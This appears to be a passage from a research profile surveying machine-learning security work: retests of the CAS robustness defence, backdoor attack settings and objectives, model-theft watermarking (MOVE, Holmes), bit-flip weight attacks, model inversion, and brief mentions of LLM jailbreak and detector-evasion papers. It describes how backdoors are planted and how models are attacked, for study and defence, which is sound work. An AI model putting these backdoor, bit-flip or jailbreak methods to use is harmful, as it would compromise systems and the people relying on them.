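Researchers have retested a defence from 2021 more extensively, and it has performed badly. An image network's inner layers consist of channels, each of which responds to a different learned pattern. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, compared how ordinary and adversarial images activate the 512 channels near the end of a ResNet-18. Adversarial images activated the channels more strongly and more evenly, including channels that ordinary images of the same class rarely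 activate. Adversarial training corrected the excess strength, but adversarial images still activated some of these channels.

Their remedy, CAS, attaches a small extra classifier to an inner layer. This classifier learns how much each channel matters for each class, and the network multiplies the channels by those values before passing them on. During training, the network uses the values for the correct class. Afterwards the correct class is unknown, so it uses those for the class the extra classifier predicts. An attacker can therefore target that prediction as well as the network's final one.

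The original results varied widely with the attack. On CIFAR-10, adding CAS to plain adversarial training raised accuracy from 45% to 83% under one attack that works by querying the model. Under AutoAttack, the best model improved only from 46.6% to 47.4%. Bai and colleagues took the smaller gain as confirmation that the improvement was real.

With TRADES, CAS appeared to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 67.2% under one common attack, but the AutoAttack score at the end of training rose only from 47.5% to 48.4%. This gap should have been a warning, because a model's true resistance can be no higher than its score under the most successful permitted attack. Most of the apparent gain came from the common attack no longer working properly.

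Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a tougher test in *CIFS*, letting the attacker choose how much to target the extra classifier. Under their strongest attack, CAS lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 44.7% to 43.2%. They found that CAS helped in most settings but failed when the attack focused entirely on the added parts.

Gonçalves and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026 using the official code. Adding CAS to three forms of adversarial training, on two networks and three datasets, lowered the AutoAttack score in all 18 cases. For plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the score fell from 44.28% to 43.40%.

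Both groups were promoting their own defences, so they had a reason to want CAS to look weak. But they worked independently, and the original AutoAttack gain was small, so CAS probably does not make a model more robust against a capable attacker. Yan and colleagues' proposed replacement did no better in the 2026 tests, where it also lowered the AutoAttack score in all 18 cases.

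## Backdoors, model ownership and large-model security

### How a backdoor gets in

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs, but an attacker may also interfere while the model is being built. Yiming Li, Yong Jiang, Zhifeng Li and Xia cover this threat in their survey of backdoor attacks, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in January 2024. They distinguish three settings by what the victim gets from an outsider.

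| What comes from outside | What the attacker controls | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data only | Clean the data, change the training or repair the model |
| Training platform | The data and the training process, but not the model's design | Repair the finished model, for example by training it further on a few trusted images |
| Finished model | Everything up to delivery | Filter the inputs, and repair the model if its files are available |

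The attacker's control grows from one row to the next, so an attack that needs only poisoned data works in all three settings. The user's control shrinks, so cleaning the data helps only a user who holds it, while filtering the inputs works in every setting.

The survey describes the attacker's aims as three risks. The standard risk is the share of ordinary images that the model gets wrong. The backdoor risk is the share of images with the trigger that the model fails to classify as the attacker wants. The perceivable risk is the share of poisoned images that a person or a program can detect. The attacker wants all three to be low, so the survey combines them in one objective:

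minimise over t and w: R_s(clean images) + λ₁ R_b(poisoned images) + λ₂ R_p(poisoned images).

Here t is the trigger, w is the model's weights, and R_s, R_b and R_p are the three risks. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third aims matter. In practice, training replaces the error counts with a smooth loss, because a count changes in jumps and so gives the algorithm no gradient to follow.

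Known attacks correspond to different settings of this formula. BadNets, the first backdoor attack on deep learning, uses a fixed visible trigger with no stealth requirement, so λ₂ is zero. Its λ₁ is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones, which gives every training image equal weight. If 1,000 of 10,000 images are poisoned, λ₁ is 1/9. An infinite λ₂ rules out any trigger that the chosen detection test would catch.

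If an attacker relabels a picture of a cat as "dog", anyone who compares the picture with its label can see that something is wrong, even if the trigger is invisible. Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class.

Researchers usually report two numbers for a backdoor, benign accuracy and attack success rate. In an invented example, a model with a backdoor classifies 920 of 1,000 ordinary test images correctly, so its benign accuracy is 92%. The attacker adds the trigger to 500 images from outside the target class, and the model assigns 490 of them to that class, so the attack success rate is 98%. On these test images, the standard risk is 8% and the backdoor risk is 2%. The attacker needs both scores to be high, since a model with a benign accuracy of 60% would probably fail its owner's routine checks before anyone used the trigger.

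Li and colleagues divide defences into empirical and certified ones. An empirical defence relies on an observation about existing attacks, for instance that a trigger tends to dominate the rest of the image. It may work well until an attacker designs a trigger for which the observation doesn't hold. A certified defence is proven to work under stated assumptions, but it generally does worse in practice because real attacks seldom satisfy them.

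Later work shows some of the difficulty of comparing these methods. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, ran 20 attacks against 32 defences in 11,492 combinations. They describe an arms race in which newer methods quickly defeat new ones, and complain that researchers often test a new method against only a few rivals, models and datasets. The first author, Baoyuan Wu, worked with Xia on the weight attacks described below, though Xia did not co-write this paper.

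Yiming Li earned a mathematics degree from Ningbo University in 2018, then began a doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua. By 2023 he listed Zhejiang University and the financial technology company Ant Group as his affiliations, and by July 2025 he listed Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Yong Jiang earned his master's degree and doctorate at Tsinghua and has worked at its Shenzhen school since 2002, two years longer than Xia. His title in the author note on *MOVE* is full professor.

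### Proving that someone stole a model

The same technique can help a model's owner. A thief who cannot copy a model's files can still steal it by sending it many inputs and training a new model on its answers. The new model does a similar job but shares no files with the original, so the owner needs another way to show where it came from.

One option is a backdoor watermark, where the owner trains a backdoor into the model, keeps the trigger secret and later tries it on any suspicious model. In *MOVE*, Li and colleagues raise two objections to this method.

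First, the backdoor endangers the owner because anyone who discovers the trigger can control the model's predictions. The researchers reconstructed a pattern close to the trigger from the watermarked model itself. In their CIFAR-10 test, the watermark also reduced accuracy on unmodified images from about 92% to 85.5%.

Theft can also destroy the watermark. The researchers copied the watermarked model by distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one. The attack success rate was 100% on the original but 3.84% on the copy, so an owner who relied on the trigger would not have detected the theft.

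MOVE marks the model with a style instead:

1. The owner repaints 10% of the training images in the style of an oil painting, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on the full set.
2. The owner trains a second model on the original images, for comparison.
3. A small classifier learns to tell the two models apart by how they respond to repainted images.
4. The owner applies this classifier to the suspect model and uses a statistical test to check whether it resembles the marked model more than the comparison model does.

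The style is an "external feature", one that no image in the original dataset has. A repainted cat keeps the label "cat", so the model learns no hidden rule that an attacker could exploit.

If the owner can access the suspect model's files, the classifier uses the direction in which each weight would have to move to change the model's error on a repainted image. Otherwise, it uses the difference between the model's output probabilities for an original image and for five versions of the repainted one, some of them flipped or shifted. The test uses 10 images with file access and 100 without it.

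The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the suspect model behaved like the comparison model. The table gives p-values for CIFAR-10 when the owner has the suspect model's files. Dataset inference, the third method, looks for traces of the owner's ordinary training data without adding a mark.

| Origin of the suspect model | Backdoor watermark (BadNets) | Dataset inference | MOVE |
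|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Copy with further training | 0.28 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Distillation with the owner's data | 0.32 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Distillation without data | 0.22 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Trained on the owner's predicted labels | 0.20 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Trained on the owner's output scores | 0.23 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Independent, not stolen | 0.33 | 10⁻³¹ | 1.00 |

The backdoor watermark detected only the direct copy. Dataset inference detected the thefts but also flagged the innocent model, with more confidence than in any real theft. MOVE classified all seven models correctly. It did the same without the suspect's files, and on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The repainting left accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged but lowered it from 82.4% to 80.4% on the ImageNet subset.

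MOVE still detected the theft when the thief trained the stolen model further on up to 20% of the original data. The evidence was weaker after two successive thefts by different methods, when the p-value rose to 0.01, the threshold for detection.

The false accusation from dataset inference shows why a tiny p-value doesn't prove theft: it makes chance an unlikely explanation but leaves others open. MOVE's test might conceivably wrongly flag a competitor that had trained on paintings of its own, and one independent model per dataset is too few to estimate how often that would happen. A thief can also easily avoid the test by query, which needs output probabilities, by publishing a service that returns only labels. Li and colleagues accept that no harmless mark can be detected from labels alone, which helps explain why they wanted an official body that could demand a model's files.

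The work began as a 2021 workshop paper, which won an award, and became a conference paper in 2022. A longer version, first released later that year, came out in a leading journal in 2025 with Kui Ren as an eighth author.

### Holmes and fine-tuned models

MOVE assumes that the owner trains a model from scratch. Many companies instead fine-tune a large pretrained model, training it further on their own data. In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that MOVE can fail on such models. Xia, Linghui Zhu and Yiming Li worked on both MOVE and *Holmes*.

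They took a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with the usual share of repainted images. MOVE did not detect even a direct copy of it (p = 0.55), although it easily detected a copy of the same network trained from scratch (p = 10⁻¹⁵). The fine-tuned network had barely learned the style, classifying 17.5% of the repainted images correctly, compared with 88.2% for the network trained from scratch. Pretraining had probably given it enough to classify the ordinary images and made the repainted ones harder to learn.

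Making the network forget first, through ten rounds of training on random labels, helped it learn enough of the style for MOVE to work. But its accuracy on ordinary test images was 87.5% instead of 93.2%, a loss few owners would accept.

Holmes leaves the owner's model alone and looks for what it learned from its particular training data. The difficulty is to separate this from what any good model of the same kind would know. Holmes does so with two extra models, which the owner never releases:

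- The first starts as a copy of the owner's model. The owner picks the 10% of training images that the model has learned best, adds a trigger and a wrong label to each, and trains the copy on the altered set. This damages its memory of those images but leaves its general ability intact.
- The second starts from the same pretrained model as the owner's. The owner fine-tunes it on the training data minus the best-learned half. It has similar general knowledge but different memories.

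Subtracting the first model's outputs from those of the owner's model cancels much of their shared knowledge and leaves a trace of the specific data. Subtracting the first model's outputs from the second's gives the corresponding trace for a related model that is not a copy. A classifier learns to distinguish the two traces, and a statistical test on 100 images then determines whether the suspect carries the owner's trace. Holmes still uses a backdoor, but in a private copy where customers cannot trigger it.

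The main tests used CLIP, a widely used model pretrained on images and captions. Holmes detected all six kinds of theft on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with p-values of 10⁻⁴ or less, and did not flag the independent models as stolen. MOVE is unreliable on fine-tuned models, but it did better here than the ResNet-18 result suggests. It detected direct copies and copies with further training on both datasets, but missed most of the query-based thefts.

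Holmes has a narrower margin against flagging an innocent model as stolen. The independent CIFAR-10 model had a p-value of 0.20, which fell to 0.04 when Zhu and colleagues altered 20% of the images instead of 10%. The threshold for flagging a model was 0.01. As with MOVE, the main tests included too few innocent models to show how often the method would wrongly flag one.

### Changing a model's stored bits

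Jiawang Bai, Baoyuan Wu, Zhifeng Li and Xia studied attacks that alter a trained model in a device's memory without interfering with its training. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that stores each weight in eight bits. They changed an average of 5.57 bits to make the network assign one chosen image to a class of their choice, and succeeded with all 1,000 images they tried. Average accuracy on the test set fell from 92.16% to 88.20%, which an owner might notice, but on an ImageNet network it fell by less than a tenth of a point. Because each bit is either 0 or 1, choosing which to change is an integer-programming problem. The team solved it with an earlier method of Wu's that replaces the whole-number condition with continuous ones. Two defences increased the number of bits the attacker had to change but did not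 stop the attack. A training method that discourages weights close to zero raised the average to about 19 bits, and doubling the network's width raised it to about 9. Other proposed defences include checking the stored weights for tampering and protecting them with error-correcting codes, Xia's original subject. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, which Li and Xia co-wrote, Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reduced the number to about one bit on average, but their attacker must also control the training.

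The 2022 paper lists Wu and Xia as corresponding authors, who are responsible for a paper after publication. This often indicates a senior role, so it is better evidence of Xia's involvement than his place in the author list. Yiming Li is the corresponding author on *Holmes* and the one-bit paper.

Wu was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, in 2022 and still there in 2024. Bai was at Tsinghua's Shenzhen school in 2022, and where he works now is unconfirmed. (Neither is related in this work to Dongxian Wu or Yang Bai, the first authors of the papers on adversarial robustness.)

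### Model inversion

Model inversion is a privacy attack that uses a trained model to work out what its training data looked like, for instance by reconstructing a face from a face-recognition system. At ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, Tianqu Zhuang, Xia and four co-authors presented *Stealthy Shield Defense*, a defence against attackers who can only query the model. It uses conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory.

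Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020) had already proposed limiting the information that a model's prediction carries about its input, although a prediction must carry some of that information to be useful.

Suppose a system recognises two people, Ann and Ben, from two photographs each, all four equally likely. It gives "Ann" a probability of 0.90 and 0.80 for Ann's photographs, and 0.15 and 0.25 for Ben's. All four outputs differ, so each one identifies the exact photograph and carries two bits of information. One bit identifies the person, which is the system's purpose, and the other identifies which of that person's photographs was used, which nobody needs to know.

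Conditional mutual information counts only what the output reveals about the input once the correct class is known. In symbols, with X the input, Y its class and Ŷ the output,

I(X; Ŷ) = I(Y; Ŷ) + I(X; Ŷ | Y).

In the example this is 2 = 1 + 1. If the system gave "Ann" 0.85 for both of Ann's photographs and 0.20 for both of Ben's, the last term would drop to zero and the system would still recognise everyone. The conditional version is appealing because it penalises only the unnecessary bit, measured by the last term, while a penalty on the total would discourage both bits. But even a system with no such leak must distinguish Ann from Ben, so it reveals something about how they differ.

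Two of Xia's other papers from 2025 also have conditional mutual information in their titles, one on shrinking training datasets and one on reducing hallucinations in models that handle both images and text. Xia, Hao Fang and Bin Chen are co-authors of all three. Chen also works with Xia on locally repairable codes, so this is one of the clearer links between Xia's research in coding theory and in machine learning.

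### Security of large models

Kuofeng Gao is Xia's most frequent co-author on jailbreaks and an author of all four of Xia's 2025 preprints that dblp lists with "jailbreaking" in the title. One of them, *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (October 2025), has seven authors, including Yiming Li and Xingjun Ma. Its title takes a condition familiar from adversarial images, that a person should not notice the change, and applies it to text.

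Gao's earlier papers with Xia also moved from image classifiers to larger models. In 2022 Gao and Jiawang Bai worked with Xia on attacks that flip stored bits. In 2024 they published a backdoor attack on CLIP, and Gao was first author of a paper on images that make a vision-language model use more energy and take longer to respond. That paper explains why Xia's CV lists energy attacks among its topics.

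Xia's co-authors often work on both attacks and defences. In May 2025 Gao, Li, Bai, Xia and three others released an attack on copyright protection for datasets used to personalise image generators, although Li and Xia had previously proposed several ways to protect datasets. The same month, Xia co-wrote a preprint on rewriting AI-generated text to evade detectors, and in September another on a better detector. This is normal in security research, where there is little reason to trust a defence that nobody has tried to break, as the history of channel-wise activation suppressing showed.

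As of January 2026, dblp listed only two papers by Xia from that year, one on codes and one on image compression. His latest confirmed security work is therefore the 2025 papers on large models, and most of those on jailbreaks and text detection were still preprints then.

Gao's current post is unconfirmed. Xia's Tsinghua University page does not list his students, and the author notes on the papers do not list supervisors, so it is unclear whether he supervised Li, Bai or Gao.
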